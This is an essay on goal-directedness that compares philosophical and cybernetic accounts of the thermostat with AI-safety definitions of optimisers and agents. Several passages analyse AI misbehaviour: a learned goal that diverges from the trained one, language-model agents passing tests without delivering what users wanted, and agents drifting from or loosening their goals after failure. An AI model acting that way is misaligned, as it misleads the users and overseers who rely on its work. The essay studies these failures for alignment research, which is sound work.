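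Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats refutes itself, because the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He thought people talk as if thermostats perceive things because tools extend human purposes, and we naturally describe a tool by the purposes it serves. Beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and the "hunk of metal on the wall" cannot have beliefs of any of these kinds. If it could, so could telephones and light switches. Minds would then be everywhere, and a science of the mind could not explain what sets them apart.

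Searle said that he was asserting this rather than arguing for it. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that minds would be everywhere, because talk of beliefs is worth using only where it best expresses what somebody knows. This is sometimes true of thermostats. A child can understand that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. McCarthy compared such simple cases to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to describe an empty set or a single object, but a number system would be worse without 0 and 1.

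McCarthy's condition stops beliefs from spreading to light switches, but it makes whether something has beliefs depend on the observer. The candle story may be the best description a child has, while a heating engineer has a better one, so the same thermostat would have beliefs for the child but not for the engineer. Searle wanted a difference that lies in the system. His own explanation accounts for how people talk about tools, but people also say that the body keeps its blood sugar at a certain level, and nobody uses blood sugar regulation as a tool. His list of what real beliefs are like also doesn't apply to the cybernetic definition of a goal, which doesn't require beliefs.

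### Enriching the thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what one would have to add to a thermostat for its beliefs and goals to be taken more seriously. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes an "intentional strategy" for predicting behaviour, in which one treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. He claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one.

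Dennett denied that this makes beliefs depend on the observer. Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict people from physics alone, as engineers predict thermostats. Dennett replied that such Martians could calculate the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

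A plain thermostat shows much less of a pattern. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of a room or a boiler. Nothing inside the control box makes its setting a temperature, so with a different sensor and output the same box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The heater with a dial setting of 20° and a loop gain of 9 holds a room at 18° in freezing weather. If the same box worked a valve on a tank that would otherwise drain, with the same gain and the setting now meaning 20 centimetres, it would hold the water at 18 centimetres.

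Dennett then adds to the device:

- It gets an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is.
- It gets some geography, so that it can infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December.
- It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job, such as controlling the speed of a train, where shivering people and fuel prices have no bearing. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is left in practice, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though in principle another interpretation is always possible, even for people. He says there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents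 its world, but the differences of degree are so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works inside.

For the cyberneticians' definitions, this suggests that having a goal is separate from having a goal *about* something. Negative feedback is enough for a system to hold a signal near a reference value, but what the signal stands for depends on how the system is connected to the world. The fewer connections it has, the less we can say about what its signal stands for.

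The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of Dennett's account but wanted to exclude the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition", which allows talk of wants and thoughts only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal may respond to many different signs of food with many different movements, which share only a tendency to get it fed.

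An ordinary thermostat is like the sea creature, because a low reading always closes the switch. The enriched one is like the second animal, because a shivering guest, a spoken complaint and a Winnipeg address have little in common except that they indicate a cold room. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, but points out that a system can be too low on the scale to qualify at all. His condition is more useful than McCarthy's because it depends on how varied the system's behaviour is, not on how much the observer knows. But it is a condition for having wants and thoughts, and a thermostat that fails it can still correct errors.

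### Measuring how goal-directed something is

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose measures for Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after being pushed off course, and plasticity by how much longer its path becomes when it starts further away. They compare the path with a straight run to the goal rather than checking only whether the thing arrives, because something that wanders at random along a line or over a flat surface will eventually reach the goal unless a barrier or a repelling force prevents it. A bacterium that starts a millimetre further from a piece of sugar has perfect plasticity if its path grows by one millimetre, and much lower plasticity if its path grows by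 ten.

Researchers tested measures of persistence and plasticity on bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and on a person following heat, and concluded that the two are partly independent. "Goal-directed" may therefore cover two or more properties. The measures can also apply to a thermostat if we treat the temperature of the house as the thing that moves.

Lee and McShea set no threshold score for goal-directedness, and they apply the measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They need this restriction because a marble that rolls straight to the bottom of its bowl would score very well. An investigator also has to choose the goal first, and the choice affects the result. In freezing weather, the heater with a gain of 9 settles at 18° although its dial is set to 20°. If sunshine warms the room to 19° and then fades, the temperature drifts back to 18°. This counts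 as persistence if the goal is 18°, but as movement away from the goal if the goal is the dial setting. Lee and McShea also describe a torpedo that the sounds of passing whales draw off course. They count the whales as a distraction because the ship is the target, but someone who knew only that the torpedo followed sound could as easily have counted the ship as the distraction.

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock also have a theory of what goal-directed things have in common. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they argue that a larger "field" surrounds and guides each one. For a torpedo, the field is a ship's noise in the water; for a dung beetle rolling its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, it is the Milky Way; and for cells in an embryo, it is chemical gradients. The field is present wherever the thing goes, so it can correct the thing's course after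 a push, which explains persistence. The thing can also start from anywhere in the field, which explains plasticity. The theory makes no sharp division between living and non-living things.

Babcock and McShea (2023) add, in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, that a goal-directed thing needs some freedom to stray from its goal. A lion that always caught its gazelle, for example, would never have to try. A thermostat meets this standard well enough, since the temperature drifts and the furnace may be too weak to bring it back.

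Field theory is right that the torpedo's machinery alone cannot explain its path, but the field cannot determine the torpedo's goal. A lamp does not determine whether a machine seeks light or avoids it. Similarly, a thermostat's sensor responds to the temperature of the air in the room, but nothing in the air makes 20° the target.

### Where the reference value comes from

The equations of a feedback loop have the same gap, because the reference value *r* appears in them as a given. A loop with *r* at 20 and another with *r* at 12 obey the same equations. Feedback explains how each system pursues its goal, but not why one has a goal of 20 and the other 12. That explanation must come from outside the loop, and there are several places to look for it.

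| Source of the value | Example | What changes it | What happens if the value is a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | the dial of a thermostat | someone turns the dial | the user feels cold and turns it again |
| A designer | the 45° limits on the homeostat's magnets | someone rebuilds the machine | the machine keeps to it until someone does |
| Evolution | the range in which the body keeps its blood sugar | inherited differences, over generations | the organism leaves fewer descendants |
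| A higher loop | the position in which a soldier holds an arm to point at a helicopter | the output of the higher loop, within moments | the higher loop's error grows and it sends a new value |

A user is a special case of a higher loop. When a householder feels cold, that is an error in their own loop, and they correct it by turning up the dial. The person and the thermostat form a small hierarchy of the kind Powers described, with the higher loop in the person and the lower one in the thermostat. The thermostat's loop holds the reading near 20°, but the goal of 20° rather than 17° comes from the householder.

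In Powers's theory, the chain of higher loops ends in values built into the species by natural selection, which has no purposes. If an animal can have its own goals even though a purposeless process supplied their starting points, it is hard to see why a machine should lack goals merely because a person supplied its starting points. By Bennett's account, Dennett treats the two alike, so that a machine's desires depend on what its owners want it for and an animal's on what evolution selected its features for. Bennett objects that people recognised the wants of animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. In his view, what matters is how the animal behaves and would behave in different surroundings. If he is right, the history of a reference value explains how it got there but doesn't settle whether the system has a goal, so the fact that a person set the dial doesn't show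 that the thermostat lacks one.

Jonas's appeal to need is more promising. The thermostat, like the homeostat, loses nothing when its regulation fails, whereas an animal may die. Jonas thought that no mechanical account could capture this difference. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have since tried to give one in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They argue that an organism's parts channel flows of matter and energy in ways that maintain one another, and so maintain the whole. For example, blood vessels carry the sugar that feeds the cells that repair the vessels.

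Some boilers protect themselves by regulating: they fire up to keep their own pipes from freezing and cracking. But a boiler doesn't make its pipes or its sensor, while an animal makes nearly all of its parts. The household thermostat does not even protect itself. It seems fairest to say that it has a goal in the sense the cyberneticians defined, but no stake in reaching it. Anyone who thinks that a purpose requires a stake will conclude that feedback is too weak a criterion, and will need to add something like Moreno and Mossio's condition.

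### The purpose put into the machine

In his 1960 *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener warned that some machines act so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot interfere in time once they have started them. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it will not stop. He also described a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival.

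This warning is more pressing on the cybernetic account, which locates the machine's purpose in a reference value and a sensor, because neither contains the user's reasons. The householder wants to be comfortable, but the thermostat receives only a temperature setting. If a candle warms the sensor, the thermostat keeps the sensor at that temperature while the rest of the room gets cold.

A feedback loop also counteracts attempts to correct its result. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C, it is freezing outside, and someone who would prefer 15°C opens a window instead of turning the dial. The loop compensates for the open window as it would for any other disturbance. If half the heat escapes, the heater with a gain of 9 raises its output by about 80%, and the room stays warmer than the person wanted. The better the controller, the less anyone can change the result without changing the reference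 value.

A badly set thermostat does little harm, because the room cools slowly and the householder notices the discomfort and resets the dial long before anything serious happens. Wiener worried about machines whose results would arrive before anyone had noticed the mistake. He also worried that people would understand too little of what a learning machine was doing to know when to step in. He cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat Samuel, as evidence that a machine could go beyond its designer's abilities while still pursuing the goal its designer had given it.

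## How definitions of goal-directed AI handle the thermostat

When Wiener warned about the purpose people put into a machine, he was thinking mainly of purposes that somebody specifies. Engineers who use machine learning have less control over the purpose. They choose a score, and training adjusts the program until it scores well, but the program may end up pursuing something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical program that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program might head for the doors or for the red objects, and its behaviour in training fits both goals equally well. Scheffler had raised the same problem by asking whether a cat was after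 a mouse or a bowl of cream.

Researchers who worry about such programs need to say what it means for a program to have a goal. Most of them came to the question from computer science, without drawing on cybernetics, but they soon had to deal with the same test cases, the marble and the thermostat, and they added a bottle cap as another.

### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) describes a programmer who uses training to select a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into actions. Without the programmer knowing, the controller might itself choose actions by how well they score on some measure that had merely correlated with the reward so far. Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply to a program's code before running it. He used the term "optimiser", which in this literature means a system that works to make some quantity high, so it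 means much the same as "goal-directed".

On a simple definition, a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A thermostat meets this definition if the quantity is the warmth of a room in winter. A bottle cap also meets it if the quantity is the water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would evaporate or spill. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. He added his own liver as a second example because one could reply that a bottle cap is too simple to count. Nobody would say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, but it meets the definition. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him much richer.

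One reader of Filan's post proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some quantity tends to rise. This excludes the bottle cap, which senses nothing and can do only one thing. It also means the liver does not optimise the bank account, because it senses only the blood. The proposal is close to the definition that remained after the marble and pendulum counterexamples, though the reader did not mention the 1943 paper. The reader also noticed that bubbles in boiling water might qualify, since they move towards lower pressure. Requiring control over a separate store of energy would have excluded them, because the surrounding water pushes them up.

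Filan later realised that the simple definition also leaves out real optimisers, as he explains in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to Frankfurt's thought experiments against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Suppose a second thermostat with the same setting takes over whenever the first one fails. The room would be just as warm without the first thermostat, so under the definition the first thermostat does nothing to keep the room warm. C. B. Martin's example of a live wire raised a similar problem for counterfactual accounts of dispositions.

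Filan hoped for a definition based on a system's internal workings. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one that avoided his counterexamples.

### Searching inside

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system "is optimized to do", its purpose, from what it optimises for, its goal. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective, which the system must represent explicitly. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer searched through possible lids for one that holds water in, but it has no goal because it does no searching itself.

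By this standard a thermostat has a purpose but no goal. Its dial may represent a temperature, but the device never compares courses of action. Most organisms also fail the standard. Hubinger and colleagues argue that plants only carry out rules that evolution selected, whereas human brains can search for plans. This search lets people do things that evolution never selected, such as building computers.

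Some definitions of goal-directed AI look at a system's internal workings, with good reason, because any behaviour maximises some objective. Even a brick maximises the objective of behaving like a brick. Nagel had made a similar objection to definitions that admit nearly every process. A program that computes its actions from an objective differs because it will probably keep pursuing that objective in surroundings that its training never included. A thermostat that nobody can move to a new task doesn't pose that risk.

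Hubinger and colleagues' definition has no close ancestor in cybernetics. The nearest is the homeostat's search through its wirings, but the homeostat can test a wiring only by using it. The relay contacts that determine success also represent a goal no more clearly than a thermostat's dial does, and Frederick Adams's account had the same difficulty with the dial. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing a coherent objective.

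### Selection and control

Demski (2019) thought this definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* splits optimisation into two kinds. A selection process builds one candidate after another, gets a score for each and outputs one of them. It can try the options in any order, and only the last choice matters. His example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path, gets no information about where other paths would have led, and limits its later options with every turn.

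The search definition covers only selection. A missile that tracks its target with a simple model and steers by formula would have no goal on that definition, although it contains a model of the world and calculates how to hit something. Demski found this hard to accept, and thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before they start to search. He described some cases in rough order:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
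- A thermostat corrects a sensed quantity. Similar devices could do so without storing the target in any one place.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat.
- A guided missile adds a model of its target.
- A chess program is a controller, since every move in a game counts, but it contains a selection process that examines many moves before making one.

On this view the thermostat is a controller, and Demski imagined a measure of "control power" that would score it high and the bottle cap very low. He took the word "control" from control theory, so his proposal brings back much of the 1943 definition. The homeostat is also a controller, even while it tries one wiring after another, because each wiring it tries moves its magnets. Demski similarly treats a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines as facing a control problem, because every pull has a real cost or payoff.

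Control is harder to measure than selection. An observer can list the options open to a selection process and compare its output with a random choice. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what else could have happened and may have to guess which quantity the controller regulates. Demski gave no formal definition of the distinction and wrote that he was still somewhat confused.

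### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without singling out a part that does the optimising. Such a system tends to move to a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program will still arrive at 1.414. Another example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

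Billiard balls, satellites and bottle caps fail the test. If someone moves one billiard ball while others are rolling, the balls all come to rest somewhere else. If someone pushes a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not bring back a molecule that has escaped.

Flint's definition is very close to Braithwaite's plasticity and Nagel's persistence, but Flint relates it to dynamical systems theory, where mathematicians call such a target set an attractor. Like Ashby, Flint accepts the marble, as a weak optimising system. A ball in a valley becomes part of a stronger one when a robot is added whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, because the robot can also lift the ball over a barrier. Flint's definition improves on Ashby's by requiring the target set to be small. By Ashby's standard, gas spreading evenly through a flask was adapted to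 the flask, but it fails Flint's requirement because nearly all possible arrangements of the gas are even ones. Flint argues on the same grounds that the universe, as it runs down, is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

A heated house easily meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, since in steady weather it settles near the same temperature from any ordinary starting point. Flint thinks it is a bad question to ask whether the thermostat by itself is an optimiser, like asking which part of a car does the moving. He says the same about Filan's example of the liver.

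Flint also describes retargetability, which is how small a change will give a system a different target. Altering a few memory cells would make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley, but no tiny change does this to the ball and valley alone. Flint does not require retargetability, but it separates some cases that were hard to tell apart. The heated room and the room over a large warm pool follow the same equation, but turning a dial changes the heated room's target, while changing the other room's target requires warming or cooling all the water. The sun also has no simple control for changing its target. A compass needle is a harder case, because a small magnet held beside it changes where it settles.

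A critical reviewer, commenting under the essay, objects that the definition only describes an attractor and leaves out learning. The reviewer holds that an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, a pandemic and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, though they call for quite different precautions from AI.

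### When the heater starts to cool

In 1917, Perry refused to call the thermostat purposive because nothing in it changes when it fails. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a formal definition, on which a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, if its actions came to have different effects. Of these accounts, only this one presents its definition as a possible elaboration of cybernetics, which it sums up, citing Ashby and Wiener, as the view that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective.

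Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice underfoot. A quarter of the time, it slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese 70% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that heads left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice were worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, these figures would swap, and the mouse would do better by heading away from the likely position of the cheese. If it learns about the ice over repeated trials and changes its rule, the cheese was a reason for what it did. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. Definitions that consider only what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent, which Kenton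 and colleagues see as a weakness.

Under one definition, a system is an agent only if it would adapt when its actions began to have different effects. A thermostat fails this test. If its heater started to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold. It does respond to an open window, but by applying the same rule to a lower reading. The homeostat passes because it rewired itself when Ashby reversed one of its connections. So do the people in Marken and Powers's experiment, who adapted when the handle they were using began to work in reverse.

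However, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. They treat machine learning the same way. Most trained programs stop changing once training ends, so the program alone is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Similarly, the coats of Sommerhoff's hares are adapted to snow only if one counts the winters that shaped their ancestors.

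If the process that made a system counts as part of it, too many things qualify as agents. The manufacturer of a bottle cap would have made it wider for a wider bottle, so the cap and its manufacturer together are an agent, but the goal belongs to the manufacturer, as Jonas said of the torpedo. Leaving that process out also gives odd results. A thermostat would count as an agent if it had one extra relay that reversed the connection to the heater whenever heating had made the room colder, while a program that plays excellent chess by a fixed learned rule would not. We also can't use the definition to predict what the program with the red doors will do in its new maze, because that depends on the rule it ended up with.

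### How well a goal predicts

A goal might also show itself in how much it helps a forecaster. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do, and turn that into a score. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes one way. A forecaster with no theory gives each direction a probability of one half. Another forecaster supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, perhaps not very reliably, and picks the degree of reliability that fits best. The score is the second forecaster's advantage, in logarithms. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it is

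0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect.

An observer can treat a thermostat as choosing between furnace on and furnace off each time it reads the temperature, with a room near the dial setting as its goal. If it always makes the best choice, it scores 0.69 for each reading, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its choices just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that one could give such systems negative scores. A marble would also score well if an observer counted its direction of roll as a choice between left and right. The definition of the score allows this, so whether the marble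 counts as goal-directed depends on what the observer calls a choice.

The score does reflect Sommerhoff's view that hitting a small target is better evidence of a goal than hitting a large one. In a simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best possible policy each time. The score fell as the goal became easier, because more policies succeed by luck. In the same way, a thermostat that only has to keep a room between 0° and 30° gives little evidence of a goal.

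MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always acts in the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. If the chosen variables leave out the one a system really pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the circumstances, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. The paper therefore describes the score as the *evidence* of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

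### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, they replace a mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. But if every move leads to the same result, assuming the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so the score is correctly zero.

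Their harder question is how detailed the description of a goal should be. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. One can always add another condition to the description, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. They also imagine a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so inspecting the mouse alone would not reveal the whole goal. When two mice compete for the cheese, each must reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become too long to carry out.

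Experiments can answer some of these questions. A yellow block would show whether the mouse is after yellow things, just as blue doors would test the maze program and a second lamp showed what the plankton followed. No series of experiments rules out every finer description, but that does not mean the score is in the eye of the beholder. Sommerhoff's definition also required someone to say which outcome and which variations count. After that, the score is a matter of fact, and two observers with the same variables will get the same result. MacDermott and colleagues had already accepted that the score depends on the variables, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

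They also tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internal settings. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from those settings. It did no better than guessing. They conclude that many different settings can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports a claim about goals in general, because a network that sorts points into two classes does not pursue anything, and the result may reflect the method used to read the settings.

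Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite this criticism as a reason to study behaviour and internal workings together. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to move one step at a time to a goal square in a maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

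Arghal and colleagues then trained a decoder to reconstruct the maze from the activity inside the model. They called this reconstruction a cognitive map, after Tolman's work on rats. The map was blurred, and in the largest mazes it placed the goal within two squares of the right position on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right according to the map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal with a poor picture of where it was. But a random move would also have fitted the map fairly often, because in an open maze two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal. Changing the activity in a single layer of the model did not alter its moves, so the map may not guide them.

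This is a useful reply to the claim that internal evidence is hopeless, but it doesn't help with the question about detail, because the researchers had written the goal into the instructions and so knew it from the start.

### Feedback in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions, acts through tools such as a code editor, reads the results and acts again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, think cybernetics is the missing science of such systems, and call their programme "agent cybernetics". In their scheme, the growing written record of the task is the state of the system, the model is the regulator and the tool results are the feedback.

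The scheme explains one common failure well. An agent that writes code may see that a test has failed, record the failure and continue with the same plan. Wang and colleagues call this feedback blindness. The agent receives the information but does not use it to correct its actions, so it behaves like the heater that reads only the outdoor temperature and does not adjust when somebody opens a window. Wang and colleagues recommend that the software around the model reject further edits until the model has written down why the test failed.

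Wang and colleagues also use cybernetics to explain goal drift. As the agent's record fills with error messages and partial results, the original instructions become a smaller part of it, and the agent begins to pursue more immediate goals, such as getting the current block of code to run. They treat this as a failure of homeostasis and propose two loops, following Ashby. The fast loop puts the original specification back into the record every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what is finished, unfinished and broken. If the same items stay broken for several checks in a row, the slow loop reformulates the goal or asks a person. These are recommendations in a position paper, which supports them by argument alone.

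The comparison with homeostasis is weakest at the sensor. A thermostat finds its error by subtracting one temperature from another, but an agent's current behaviour can't be subtracted from an instruction in English. In programming, tests can stand in for the subtraction, but they can mislead, like a thermometer next to a candle, because an agent can pass every test without giving the user what they wanted. In most other work, a person or a model has to judge how far the agent has strayed. If the judge is the agent's own language model reading the same overlong record, its judgement may drift along with its behaviour.

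Unlike the homeostat's slow loop, which changed the wiring and left the 45° limit alone, the slow loop in Wang and colleagues' scheme can also change the limits. A homeostat that widened its limits whenever a magnet crossed them would soon stop switching, and every wiring would count as a success. An agent that may reformulate its goal after repeated failure could avoid failure in the same way, by loosening the goal, so asking a person is the more important half of the proposal.

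Feedback also does not explain where the goal comes from. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with making purpose something an engineer could build, but points out that feedback explains how a system moves towards a target only once that target is active. A personal assistant might receive a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Nothing in the signals determines which should come first, or whether the assistant should interrupt the user. For Ferreira, an agent must also weigh what matters in the situation, which a thermostat cannot do. Powers would have answered that a higher loop selects among the targets of the lower ones, but this leaves the higher loop's own goal unexplained, as it did with human ambitions.

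*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within the concept of control. It uses cybernetics, including requisite variety, to define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening is part of achieving them. By this definition, a householder with a thermostat is in control because the householder sets the temperature and the thermostat maintains it. If the dial jams at 30°, the feedback still works, but the householder has lost control of the temperature. An AI system could likewise cause people to lose control without seeking any for itself.

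### Five systems compared

The table applies the older and newer criteria to five systems. Its chess program searches through possible moves by fixed rules, and its language-model agent has a network that does not change during a task. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the chess program adapts to a change in the game, such as knights moving differently, only if somebody gives it the new rules. The language-model agent can read about such a change or discover it from the results of its actions.

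Whether the agent searches internally is unsettled. Arghal and colleagues could predict their model's next move 66% of the time from its internal activity after it had reasoned, against 25% by guessing. They could predict all of its next five moves correctly about 7% of the time from its activity before it reasoned, against 0.1% by guessing. The model therefore prepares some moves in advance, but this does not show that it compares alternatives.

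| Criterion | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Homeostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects an error by negative feedback (1943 paper) | no | yes | yes | loosely, by responding to each new position | yes, if it acts on the results it reads |
| Action varies to match circumstances (Sommerhoff) | only if the bowl's shape counts as a mechanism | yes | yes | yes | yes |
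| Plasticity and persistence (Nagel, without the independence condition) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, until its goal drifts |
| Changes its own rule after failure (Ashby) | no | no | yes | no | partly, by changing its plan |
| Holds a sensed quantity near a reference value (Powers) | no | yes | yes | no obvious quantity | no obvious quantity |
| Reaches a small target set from a wide basin (Flint) | yes, weakly | yes, together with the room | yes | yes, against weaker players | yes, on tasks it does reliably |
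| Searches using an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | no | no | partly, by trying wirings out | yes | unsettled |
| Would adapt its policy if its actions had other effects, leaving out its maker (Kenton and colleagues) | no | no | yes | yes, if it has the new rules | yes, if it learns of the change |
| A goal predicts its choices better than chance (MacDermott and colleagues) | only if its direction counts as a choice | yes | yes for when it switches, no for which wiring comes next | yes | yes, if the goal concerns more than its own text |
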